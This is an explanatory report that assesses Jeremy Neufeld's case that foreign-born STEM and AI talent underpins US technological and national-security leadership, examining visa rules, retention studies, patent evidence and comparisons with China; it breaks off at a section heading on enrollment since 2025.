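# Jeremy Neufeld's argument that AI and STEM talent is a US national-security asset

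## Who is Jeremy Neufeld, and what does he argue?

Jeremy Neufeld directs immigration policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Since 2022 he has argued that the United States owes much of its technological lead to scientists, engineers and company founders from other countries, and that outdated visa rules are driving them away while China tries to attract them. He treats talent in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as an asset in a contest between states, and since 2025 he has focused especially on talent in artificial intelligence.

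According to his biography at the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, Neufeld has a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Maryland and worked as an immigration analyst at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. The center's list of his writings includes a 2021 commentary on "recapturing" green cards left unused in earlier years and a 2022 study, written with five co-authors, of how existing visas could support a skills partnership with Central America.

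The Institute for Progress (IFP) opened in January 2022. Its launch essay, *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), began with the long decline in productivity growth since the 1970s and gave IFP's goal as speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress. Immigration is one of IFP's programs, alongside research funding, building permits, biotechnology and AI. In October 2026 IFP also published a plan for doubling the US lead over China in AI. IFP's focus helps explain why Neufeld writes about immigrants chiefly as an input to research and industry.

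### The argument

Neufeld's argument starts from the difference in population between the United States, which has 4 percent of the world's people, and China, which has about four times as many. In *STEM Immigration Is Critical to American National Security*, an essay that the Institute for Progress published in March 2022, he wrote that for every percentage point China adds to the STEM share of its workforce, the United States would have to add four to keep up. China has also produced more graduates with advanced STEM degrees than the United States every year since the mid-2000s. He argues that training more Americans helps but cannot close a gap of that size.

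Neufeld also argues that a few exceptional people decide where a technology develops. His favorite example, in Neufeld (2025), *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, compares two scientists. Katalin Karikó came from Hungary in 1985 and did the work behind mRNA vaccines at American universities. Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer with degrees from Caltech and MIT, wanted to stay but could not get a green card. He went home, and the Chinese company Huawei built 5G technology on his "polar codes", a method of correcting errors in transmitted data. Neufeld credits older, looser immigration rules for the United States getting the vaccine and blames the newer rules for China getting 5G.

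The dates do not support blaming the 1990 caps for Arikan's departure. He finished his doctorate at MIT in 1985 and was teaching in Ankara by 1987, so he left under the same pre-1990 law that had let Karikó in. His case does show how much one researcher can matter, and that the United States trained him and failed to keep him.

Both countries have a shortage of talent, but the United States can recruit from the whole world, and Neufeld argues that China cannot easily copy this. *The Immigration Advantage in the U.S.-China Strategic Contest for STEM Talent* (Neufeld, 2024) cites an estimate that 57 percent of the patent-holding inventors who moved between countries from 2000 to 2010 went to the United States. These inventors bring their own skills and, by his account, also make the Americans they work with more productive.

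Finally, Neufeld criticizes the limits on green cards and skilled-work visas. Congress set the present green card limits in 1990, and the limit on the main skilled-work visa follows from a 2000 law. Neufeld points out that when Congress chose these numbers, there was no surplus of applicants and no line. Demand has since grown, but the limits haven't changed, so applicants are now admitted by chance or by when they joined the queue, regardless of ability.

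### From student visa to green card

Most skilled immigrants arrive without a permanent right to stay and pass through a series of temporary permissions, which Neufeld compares to a funnel.

| Stage | What it allows | Annual limit | Method of allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 visa | Study at a US institution | None; 350,000 to 400,000 new students a year | Open to admitted students who qualify |
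| Optional Practical Training (OPT) | Work for one year after graduation, or three with a STEM degree | None | Application |
| H-1B visa | Skilled work for a sponsoring employer for three years, renewable once | 85,000 new visas for most private employers | Lottery |
| Employment-based green card | Permanent residence | About 140,000, including spouses and children | Queue, with a cap for each country |

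The US recruits foreign talent through the F-1 student visa. In *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (2026), given to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Neufeld called universities the country's "front door" for talent and described the later visas as mainly ways to keep people who are already in the country. About 54 percent of F-1 graduates go on to OPT, which gives them time to find an employer willing to sponsor them. Of those on the longer STEM version, 52 percent eventually move to an H-1B.

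The H-1B visa is the first major bottleneck. According to *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*, from USCIS, the agency that handles visa petitions, the cap is 65,000 visas open to any qualified worker plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from a US institution. Universities and nonprofit and government research bodies are "cap-exempt" and may sponsor workers at any time. Other employers must enter a lottery. In spring 2025 they submitted more than 358,000 registrations, and USCIS selected about 120,000 to fill 85,000 places, since not every selection leads to an approved petition. Each registration therefore had roughly a one-in-three chance of selection. The lottery was purely random until 2026, when it began to favor higher Wage Levels, the Labor Department's grades of pay and seniority within an occupation. Because the grades are relative to each occupation, a senior worker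 in a modestly paid field can have better odds than a junior worker in a highly paid one.

An employer's green card petition gives the worker a place in line, and even after it is approved the worker must wait for a card to become available. Of the 140,000 employment-based cards available each year, about 120,000 fall in the three categories that select for skills or jobs, which are EB-1 (extraordinary ability, leading academics and multinational managers), EB-2 (advanced degrees) and EB-3 (other workers). More than half of these go to the workers' families, which leaves some 60,000 a year for the workers themselves, while more than a million approved petitions are waiting.

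How long a person waits for a green card depends on where they were born, because the per-country cap is the same for India as for Iceland. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2020 that an Indian joining the EB-2 line that year would wait 195 years, and one joining in 2030 would wait 436. The estimates were 18 and 51 years for Chinese applicants, and a year or less for most other nationalities. With waits this long, many Indians in the line will never reach the front.

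While they wait for a green card, workers with an approved petition can renew the H-1B a year at a time, but its restrictions still apply. A new employer must file its own paperwork and pay the fees again. A child who turns 21 before the green card comes through loses legal status. Founding a company is even harder than changing employers, because an H-1B holder must be an employee without sole control of the business. Neufeld argues that these rules keep researchers in universities, where the visa is secure, when they might otherwise have joined or started companies.

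Skilled people can also come to the US on visas that have no cap. Only about 10,000 people a year receive the O-1A visa, which is for extraordinary ability. The J-1 exchange visa brings in about 100,000 scholars, researchers and other skilled visitors a year, including most postdoctoral researchers.

Nearly every stage of this route was changing in 2026. Students could once stay for as long as their course took, but under a July 2026 regulation, those who need more time must apply for an extension, which officials may refuse, according to Brookings' *What does the new duration of status rule mean for international students*. A September 2025 presidential proclamation required employers bringing new H-1B workers from abroad to pay $100,000. A federal court struck it down in June 2026. Anderson (2026) reported in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* that the administration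 renewed it in September. A second judge blocked the fee late that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026).

Two further proposals would impose fees for people the proclamation did not cover. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap. In *Explaining the Proposed $103k H-1B Fee*, the Institute for Progress stressed that this fee would also cover foreign students already in the country, whose employers did not owe the earlier payment. In October, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a graduate's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one.

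### One argument for several audiences

Neufeld's core claim has hardly changed since 2022, but he has presented it differently to each audience. The March 2022 essay argued for one clause in the America COMPETES Act, a pending competitiveness bill. The clause would have exempted holders of advanced STEM degrees from the green-card caps. He based his case on the new semiconductor plants that Congress was about to subsidize and on the defense workforce, where by his count half of the advanced STEM workers were foreign-born. The House passed a version of the exemption, but the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, left it out.

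In an April 2024 essay in *Asia Policy*, Neufeld extended his argument to great-power rivalry and called immigration an "asymmetric advantage" over China. Much of the essay is history. He contrasts Project Paperclip, which brought German rocket scientists to America after the Second World War, with the approach of the Soviets, who learned what their German scientists knew, moved them off advanced projects and released them. The Americans offered their recruits citizenship and real responsibility, and several went on to run space centers. Neufeld concludes that a country gains most from foreign scientists when it absorbs them.

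Neufeld turned to AI in 2025, when he answered a White House request for advice on an AI Action Plan jointly with two researchers from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and an immigration lawyer. Their comment, *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2025), opened with the claim that international talent is "necessary for U.S. AI dominance". A month later, the Institute for Progress published a short count of company founders, *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025). It found that 60 percent of the leading US AI startups had at least one immigrant founder, and it referred readers to the comment.

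The fullest version of the argument, a paper for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group in October 2025, centers on merit. Neufeld complains that the system neither admits large numbers of people nor selects them carefully. He calculates that from 2018 to 2023, the pay promised to H-1B lottery winners rose by 23 percent, while the pay promised to the 85,000 best-paid entrants rose by 41 percent, so the country gave up more each year by drawing at random. In March 2026, he summarized the argument in testimony to legislators and also objected to the $100,000 payment and the new weighting of the lottery.

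His most recent statement is an August 2026 opinion piece written with the economist Adam Ozimek for City Journal, a magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute. It quotes President Trump praising foreign students and contrasts this with his administration's plan to charge them for OPT. In 2022 Neufeld was asking Congress to let more people stay, but by 2026 a good part of his effort was going into defending the existing OPT program.

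### China's own recruitment

China appears in all these texts as the rival that benefits from American complacency. In the 1980s, its government considered ways of forcing students abroad to return, and reportedly made some lecturers travel on J-1 visas because these made it harder to stay in America. That proved unworkable, and from the 1990s Beijing turned to persuasion. The Thousand Talents Plan of 2008 offered leading researchers, mostly Chinese living abroad, generous terms to come back. American officials came to see it as a channel for espionage and arrested some participants, and China stopped publicizing it at the end of 2018. Its apparent successor, Qiming, operates more quietly under the industry ministry and offers living subsidies of 500,000 to 1,000,000 yuan.

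China's ambition has since grown beyond attracting returnees. In 2021 Xi Jinping told a Communist Party conference that by 2035 China would have "competitive advantages in talent competition in many areas". In his testimony, Neufeld describes this as a goal of competing with the United States, which is a natural reading, though Xi's sentence does not name the country. China introduced a visa for young foreign STEM graduates in 2025, and the five-year plan its legislature adopted on March 12, 2026 includes an immigration system for high-tech talent.

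Neufeld conceded in 2022 that China was not yet a country of net immigration, and in 2024 that more people still leave it than arrive. He named repression, cultural homogeneity and the language as lasting obstacles. The passage on China in his 2026 testimony omits this concession, which supports his claim that America's advantage is hard to copy but also narrows the threat. If few foreigners settle in China, it gains from American visa rules mainly when its own graduates go home. An Indian engineer who gives up on a green card is more likely to move to Canada, a US ally, than to China. In 2023 Canada offered 10,000 permits to H-1B holders in the United States and filled them within 48 hours. Neufeld counts such moves as a loss too, citing research that found young migrant mathematicians two to three times as productive in the United States as equally able ones in Canada.

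## Does US technological leadership depend on foreign-born talent?

Neufeld's case combines two arguments. The first is that the United States cannot match the size of China's talent pool without recruiting abroad. The second is that a few exceptional people decide which country leads a field. These arguments need separate tests because either could be true without the other.

### Headcount and superstars

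Neufeld (2022) wrote that the United States would have to raise the STEM share of its workforce by four percentage points to match each one-point increase in China's. Workforce figures put the requirement slightly higher, at about 4.5 points. China employs about 730 million people and the United States about 163 million, so one percentage point is about 7.3 million workers in China and 1.63 million in the United States.

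Immigration on anything like the present scale cannot supply 7.3 million people either. At 60,000 green cards a year for skilled workers, it would take more than 120 years, and at twice that rate it would still take about 60. If numbers alone decided the contest, the United States would lose even with far more generous visa rules.

Neufeld's own figures contradict the headcount argument's assumption that an extra engineer adds about as much in one country as in another. His 2024 essay noted that the United States has 4 percent of the world's people but produces 26 percent of world output and wins 42 percent of science Nobel Prizes. In 2023 China had 24 of the world's top 100 science and technology clusters and the United States had 21, but the United States had eight of the top 25 and China had one. Size still matters eventually, as China had passed the United States in total research papers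 by 2018 and passed it in papers in top natural science journals in 2022.

It is hard to say whether the United States or China has more AI talent. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States is still home to more AI talent than any other country. But Digital Science, a research-data company cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

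The superstar argument assumes that exceptional researchers are hard to replace and that the country where they live gets most of the benefit from their work. Technology companies behave as though such people were irreplaceable. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. But a hiring list only shows whom a company wants, not what the field would have lost without them.

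### AI researchers and founders

Temporary visa holders earned 58 percent of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025), which uses National Science Foundation data. The foundation's statistics center, NCSES, put their share across all of science and engineering at 38 percent. Both figures understate the foreign-born share because they leave out immigrants who already have a green card or citizenship.

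A newer count comes from the Computing Research Association, which surveys university departments in the United States and Canada. Nonresidents earned 962 of the 1,909 computer science doctorates these departments awarded in 2025, or 50 percent. That figure is too low because residency was missing for 410 of the graduates. Among graduates whose residency was known, the share was 64 percent.

The standard source on leading AI researchers is a sample of authors with papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. It defines origin by the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls "a rough proxy". MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that researchers of American and Chinese origin made up 75 percent of the top AI talent at US institutions in the 2022 sample. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts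 the Chinese share at 38 percent. That leaves 37 percent for Americans, so about 63 percent took their first degree abroad. The true foreign-born share is probably higher, because people who came to the US as children or undergraduates count as American.

Those figures describe people who have already come. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year.

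The Institute for Progress found that 25 of the 42 US companies (60 percent) on the Forbes "AI 50" list for 2025 had at least one immigrant founder. But this measure counts a company with one immigrant among several founders the same as a company founded entirely by immigrants. Anthropic, for example, would qualify because one of its seven founders, Jack Clark, was born in Britain.

Huang, Arnold and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*, found that 66 percent of the companies on the 2019 list (33 of 50) had at least one immigrant founder, but only 42 percent of the founders (53 of 125) were immigrants. Chance alone can produce a gap like that. If 42 percent of founders are immigrants and founders pair up at random, 66 percent of the pairs will include an immigrant (1 − 0.58²) and 82 percent will include someone born in the United States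 (1 − 0.42²).

In his 2026 testimony, Neufeld told Congress that immigrants founded 60 percent of America's top AI startups, omitting that the figure counts startups with at least one immigrant founder. Immigrants make up 42 percent of the founders, which still supports his argument because it is more than two and a half times their share of the US population, about 16 percent. The 42 percent figure may also be an undercount, because Huang and colleagues treated 13 founders with no public record of their origins as native-born.

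Most immigrant founders seem to work with US-born co-founders. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration* (Kermani and McQuade, 2025) reports that, in a much wider sample of startups from 2000 to 2017, 33 percent had an immigrant founder and 22 percent had both immigrant and US-born founders. Compared with companies that had only US-born founders, the mixed companies had 23 percent more employees after three years, and companies founded only by immigrants had 15 percent more.

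Not all of these people came through the visas Neufeld wants to change. The Institute for Progress also points to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, who run two of the most important makers of AI chips. Both were born in Taiwan and moved to the United States as children, so neither was selected through a student or skilled-work visa.

### Patents

The broadest evidence on innovation comes from patents. In *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022) found that immigrants were 16 percent of inventors from 1990 to 2016 but produced 23 percent of patents. They identified immigrants by matching patent records to Social Security numbers, whose first five digits, until 2011, showed roughly when the government had issued them. Most Americans get a number in childhood, so someone who got one at 20 or later had probably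 come from abroad.

They then estimated how much inventors help their collaborators by studying what happened when one died young. Compared with similar inventors who had not lost a collaborator, former co-inventors produced about 16 percent less after an immigrant inventor's death and about 9 percent less after a US-born inventor's death. This is good evidence that individuals are hard to replace, though it concerns inventors in general and not just a handful of stars.

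The economists fed these estimates into a model that divides up US innovation. In a 2024 presentation, Bernstein and colleagues gave the results from which this table follows:

| Percent of US innovation | Without the other group | Gained by working with the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born inventors | 60 | 17 | 77 |
| Immigrant inventors | 15 | 8 | 23 |

The 32 percent of innovation credited to immigrants combines the 15 percent they would have produced anyway and the 17 percent they add to the work of US-born colleagues. This way of dividing credit leaves 68 percent for the US-born. The model's estimate of innovation without immigrants is more relevant to the question of dependence. In that scenario, the United States would have produced 60 percent as much innovation, a loss of 40 percent, assuming that no Americans had taken the immigrants' places. Some surely would have,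 so 40 percent is better read as an upper limit. Patents are also a poor guide to AI, where companies keep many of their best methods secret.

In 2024 Neufeld put the immigrant share of innovation at 36 percent, and in 2026 he put it at 32 percent. The higher figure came from the paper's original abstract, which the economists later revised. Neufeld also told Congress that the 32 percent covered innovation "since 1976", but McQuade, one of the paper's authors, says the period begins in 1990. A conference draft by Bernstein and his co-authors uses the earlier date, with an estimate of 30 percent.

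### The defense workforce

Neufeld's best-known defense figure, from census surveys for 2015 to 2019, is that 50 percent of workers with advanced STEM degrees in the "defense industrial base" were foreign-born, compared with 34 percent in other industries. He took his list of industries from a trade association's report, and the codes in his footnote cover much more than weapons. They include cars, household appliances, plastics, paint, telephone companies, software publishers and web hosting, so a programmer at a payroll-software company counts the same as a missile engineer. One in twelve Americans works in these industries.

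A 2024 study by Neufeld and Jordan Chase found that 37 percent of the advanced STEM degree holders working on projects funded by the Defense Department were foreign-born. Neufeld had previously found a share of 34 percent outside the defense industries, although the two figures come from different data. The Pentagon therefore relies heavily on foreign-born scientists, about as much as the rest of the economy does.

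Much defense work requires a security clearance, which normally requires citizenship, so most foreign-born engineers on defense projects have naturalized. Immigrants must usually hold a green card for five years before applying for citizenship. Most of these engineers therefore arrived long ago, and today's green card backlog will affect the Pentagon's supply of engineers years from now.

### Karikó and Arikan

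Neufeld's two favorite examples are weaker evidence than his statistics. One is Katalin Karikó, whose first American job was at Temple University. Neufeld argues that the H-1B cap of 1990 and other rules adopted in 1998 would probably have kept her out. But Congress exempted universities from the cap in 2000, and most foreign postdoctoral researchers now enter on J-1 visas, which have no cap, so the H-1B cap would not stop a researcher in her position today.

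Her career also shows how hard it is to spot a superstar. The University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995 after she failed to win grants. Ten years later, she and Drew Weissman published the discovery that made mRNA safe enough to use in medicine, for which they won the Nobel Prize in 2023. An immigration system that picked people by salary or early honors would probably have passed her over. The benefits of her work also spread beyond the United States. The German company BioNTech, which she joined in 2013, developed one of the two main mRNA vaccines and sold it with Pfizer.

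Neufeld wrote in 2024 that Erdal Arikan could not get a visa, and has since said that Arikan could not get a green card. That may have been one reason Arikan left the United States, before the 1990 caps, but he did find work there. He taught at the University of Illinois for a year before moving in 1987 to Bilkent University, a new private university in Ankara.

Erdal Arikan published polar codes in 2009, 22 years after he left the United States. 5G networks use them for control signals, which coordinate the phone and the network. The networks send the data itself using low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager, later Arikan's doctoral adviser, invented at MIT around 1960. So the 5G standard, which Neufeld uses as an example of a technology America lost, is based largely on American research.

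Neufeld also wrote that Huawei "recruited" Arikan, but Arikan stayed at Bilkent, and Huawei developed his published idea. Any American company could have done the same. If Arikan had written the paper in Illinois, Huawei could still have read it. The 2024 essay also wrongly calls his work a breakthrough in AI, a description Neufeld's later versions omit.

### Espionage

The strongest case for limiting what Chinese researchers can work on follows from the superstar argument itself, because a researcher able to do a country so much good could also do it a lot of harm. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure their relatives at home. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

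Neufeld responds to concerns about theft and espionage by citing a 2021 study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. By his account, its researchers found that American trade secrets were stolen mainly through cybercrime, which doesn't require anyone to immigrate. They found no evidence that foreign-born STEM workers were more likely than US-born citizens to spy on weapons systems. They also estimated that foreign STEM talent contributes 1.7 to 1.9 percent of GDP, far more than the losses from theft.

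This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep foreign scientists out altogether, but a weaker one to limits on particular jobs. People who work on weapons systems have usually passed a security check, unlike most employees of commercial AI labs. "Foreign-born" also includes Indians, Canadians and Germans, whose record is little evidence of how much pressure Beijing can put on its own citizens.

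The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* argues for tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive fields and openness everywhere else. It warns that broad restrictions would shrink American research and speed up China's efforts to do without American research. Neufeld's position is similar, since he also wants better vetting and counterespionage. Neither he nor Quincy settles the hard question of which AI work is sensitive.

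### China's own researchers

China increasingly trains its own AI researchers. City AM, citing figures from The Economist, reported that half of those presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. The best-known example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models rivaled American ones in early 2025. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes its team as "entirely educated in China".

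DeepSeek drew partly on researchers with experience in the United States. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. But 80 researchers had studied or worked in the United States. They were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China.

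Both sides can use these numbers. China can now staff a leading AI company mostly with people who never left the country, so American visa policy can do less to hold it back. Yet the US-trained minority stands out for its high citation counts, as Neufeld would expect. Those counts don't prove that American training made the difference, since the strongest Chinese students may also be the most likely to go abroad.

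The Quincy Institute argues instead that the competition is between whole systems, not for individual scientists. Skilled people achieve more where there are good universities, research money and companies that can turn ideas into products. If that is right, letting US laboratories decline would reduce the benefit of issuing more green cards.

### Computing power and automated research

In AI, computing power may explain the American lead as well as talent does. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. With a gap that large, American companies might be ahead even if their researchers were no better.

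Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives more weight to ideas. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If he is right, a country with plenty of talent gets more out of its computing power, and vice versa.

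AI may also take over much of the research. OpenAI wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, as soon as 2027. A country could then expand its research by building data centers, without training or admitting more researchers, and China's larger population would be less of an advantage. The few people who decide what the AI works on might still matter a great deal. But a foreign student needs a decade or more to become a citizen with a security clearance, and by then visa reform might help shipyards and chip factories more than AI labs.

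## Do the foreign graduates the United States trains stay?

Most international students leave the United States, but most of those who earn doctorates stay. Neufeld reports that 37 percent of international students who graduated between 2012 and 2021 still lived in the country in 2023. The share was 18 percent for bachelor's degrees, 43 percent for master's degrees and 80 percent for doctorates. He calls this long-term retention, but the figures include people who had not yet had to leave. The 2021 graduates had finished only two years earlier, and those with STEM degrees could still have been on OPT.

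Neufeld took these rates from Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. O'Brien (2024) had earlier estimated rates of 41 percent overall, about half for master's graduates and three-quarters for PhDs, so a difference of a few points means little.

Other estimates for PhDs are lower than 80 percent, including one by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) based on a government survey of people with American doctorates. In a footnote, Neufeld calls his 80 percent figure "likely optimistic" and cites Finn and Pennington of the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, who found that stay rates fall between five and ten years after the degree. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice produced the lowest estimate in *Brain Freeze* (2026) by comparing the number of foreign students who earned STEM doctorates with the number a national survey later found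 in the country. They suspect that other surveys miss many of the people who left, because graduates living abroad are less likely to reply.

| Estimate | Graduates | Time since degree | Still in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neufeld | All doctorates, 2012–2021 | 2 to 11 years | 80% |
| CSET | STEM PhDs, 2000–2015 | About 1 to 17 years | 77% |
| Oak Ridge | Science and engineering PhDs | 5 years | 72–77% |
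| Oak Ridge | Science and engineering PhDs | 10 years | 67–71% |
| Clemens and colleagues | STEM PhDs | 8 years | 60–65% |

Over longer periods the losses are larger. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, traced graduates through the addresses on their scientific papers. Within 15 years, 25 percent of all STEM PhDs who kept publishing had moved abroad. That number equals about half the foreign students in their classes, but some of those who left were American, so the share of foreign graduates who left is smaller. The rate has been stable for decades, which makes it hard to blame on recent policy.

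### AI researchers

Neufeld concedes that PhD retention has been "relatively stable" and that the decline is mainly among people with bachelor's and master's degrees. For AI, that means the United States has mostly kept the foreign PhDs it trains. In *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, he and his co-authors reported that 87 percent of the foreign students who finished computer science PhDs in 2017 intended to stay. Earlier research found that more than 80 percent of foreign PhD graduates specializing in AI were still in the country after five years.

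The best recent evidence concerns Chinese researchers, the group most likely to strengthen China by leaving. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, were working or studying at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Those years included the pandemic, long visa delays and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which failed.

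The overall rate can be good even if the country loses someone important. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, returned to China after earning a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI there in 2023. Many American startups now use the company's Kimi models. If a few exceptional people matter as much as Neufeld thinks, losing Yang may outweigh dozens of ordinary departures. It is less clear that visa reform would have kept him in the United States. In a CSET survey that Neufeld and his co-authors cite, only a third of the AI PhDs who had left the country called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision.

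Losses at the master's level also matter for AI because companies need many engineers without doctorates. ITIF cites a White House estimate that noncitizens earned 40 to 60 percent of AI-relevant master's degrees over five years. More than half of these graduates leave the United States if they leave at the same rate as other foreign master's graduates.

### From graduation to a work visa

By Neufeld's count, 64 percent of F-1 STEM graduates enter OPT. According to his 2026 testimony, 52 percent of those go on to an H-1B. Together, these rates imply that about 33 of every 100 F-1 STEM graduates go from OPT to an H-1B.

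The 52 percent figure, which Neufeld took from a paper by Clemens and colleagues, is probably a mistake. The paper counts 66,097 STEM graduates entering OPT each year and 23,919 moving from OPT to an H-1B. That is 36 percent of those on OPT, or 23 of every 100 graduates. The paper's counts and percentages roughly agree for PhDs and for graduates in all fields. Its estimates of how many STEM graduates later get green cards also start from the 23,919 count.

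| Of every 100 foreign STEM graduates | Number |
|---|---|
| Enter OPT | 64 |
| Move from OPT to an H-1B, by the stated rate | 33 |
| Move from OPT to an H-1B, by the counts | 23 |
| Move straight from a student visa to an H-1B | 14 |
| Remain after eight years through work visas and job-based green cards | 28 |
| Remain after eight years by any route | 38 |

Multiplying the two rates gives a poor estimate of how many graduates stay. It leaves out the 14 graduates who skip OPT, as well as people who marry an American, get asylum, or go abroad and return on a new visa. And some people who get an H-1B still leave.

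Counting only graduates who stay through the usual work visas is especially misleading for PhDs. Only about 28 of every 100 foreign PhDs remain through those visas after eight years, yet 60 to 65 percent of those in STEM are still in the country. *Rethinking immigration policies for STEM doctorates* (Roach and Skrentny, 2021) explains that people with doctorates can apply for a green card while on OPT, without holding an H-1B. Many who qualified for an EB-1 could get one in 6 to 12 months, although Indian and Chinese applicants now face a queue there too. The H-1B lottery is a much bigger obstacle for a new master's graduate than for a leading AI researcher.

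Neufeld also points out that the share of F-1 students applying to change to another visa peaked at 22 percent in 2007 and has since fallen by more than a third. Part of the decline occurred because student numbers grew while the H-1B cap stayed the same, so a smaller share of students could get an H-1B visa even if the same share wanted to stay.

### Waiting for a green card

Neufeld told Congress that each additional year of waiting for a green card lowers the retention rate of new PhDs by more than five percentage points. The estimate comes from *Wait Time for Permanent Residency and the Retention of Immigrant Doctoral Recipients* (Khosla 2017). Khosla matched surveys of people who earned American PhDs between 2001 and 2013 with the green card waits for their countries of birth. Waits varied by country and graduation year, so Khosla could compare graduates who faced different delays while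 allowing for lasting differences between countries.

Each extra year of waiting lowered the chance that a graduate was still in the country by 5.5 percentage points in the first two years after the PhD. The effect shrank to 1.2 points after three to five years and disappeared from the sixth year on. This suggests that long waits mostly led people who would have left anyway to leave sooner. Neufeld's sentence is accurate about new PhDs, but it omits that the effect fades.

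Kahn and MacGarvie (2018), in *The Impact of Permanent Residency Delays for STEM PhDs*, used similar data plus a larger survey from 2015. They compared where graduates lived with the permanent residency delays in force around the time they finished their PhDs, adjusting for economic and scientific conditions in their home countries. Each year of delay lowered the Chinese stay rate by 2.4 percentage points. Only delays of at least five and a half years affected the Indian stay rate, lowering it by 8.9 points in total. In the journal version, published under the same title, MacGarvie and Kahn (2020) revised these figures to 2.1 and 10.6 points.

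Kahn and MacGarvie also found that the effect lasted, contradicting Khosla. Their larger sample and fuller adjustments make their result somewhat more convincing, but both studies have the same weakness. Only Indians and Chinese faced long waits, so anything else that changed for those two groups at the same time could distort the result. China's universities were improving quickly in these years, and Kahn and MacGarvie found that graduates return more often to countries with strong science. They also cite research in which about 70 percent of Chinese STEM PhDs said they would rather go home if the pay were the same.

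Neither result can be applied to the 195-year wait projected for Indians who joined the EB-2 line in 2020. Multiplying 195 years by Khosla's 5.5 points gives a fall of more than 1,000 percentage points, but a stay rate cannot fall by more than 100. The 195 years is also a forecast for someone at the back of the line, whereas Khosla measured how long ago the people reaching the front had joined. That was about seven and a half years for Indians in January 2016, and Clemens and colleagues put it at 12 years now.

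Once the wait for a green card exceeds a working life, making it longer should hardly change anyone's decision about whether to stay. Neufeld accepts that the effect probably weakens at very long waits. Many Indians also stay in the country while they wait, because they can keep renewing their H-1Bs. The wait then harms their careers, which a stay rate does not measure.

### Lost applicants and misplaced researchers

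Visa limits can also discourage students from applying. Neufeld cites a 2013 study by Takao Kato and Chad Sparber of applicants to US colleges after the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000. They compared applicants from most countries with applicants from countries whose citizens could use other work visas under trade agreements. Among those who depended on the H-1B, average scores on the SAT, a college admission test, fell by 10 to 20 points because fewer high scorers applied. The drop is small for a test then marked out of 1,600, and the study concerns undergraduates, but the result supports Neufeld's claim that the strongest students, who have the most choices, are the first to look elsewhere.

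Some researchers who stay end up in jobs they might not otherwise have chosen. Neufeld also cites Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Delia Furtado, who found that foreign graduates became more likely to work at universities after the H-1B cap began to bind in 2004. Some took academic jobs outside their fields. Neufeld adds that 7 percent of foreign-born PhDs work in research and development at startups, compared with 16 percent of US-born PhDs. Visas may not explain the whole gap, since differences in fields and career plans could explain some of it.

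Top AI researchers seem freer to change jobs. Of the 87 Chinese researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in the United States, 41 now work for companies and 40 are professors. Many moved from universities to companies during the six years. Only three founded startups, though, and Neufeld says the visa rules are most restrictive for founders.

### Enrollment since 2025

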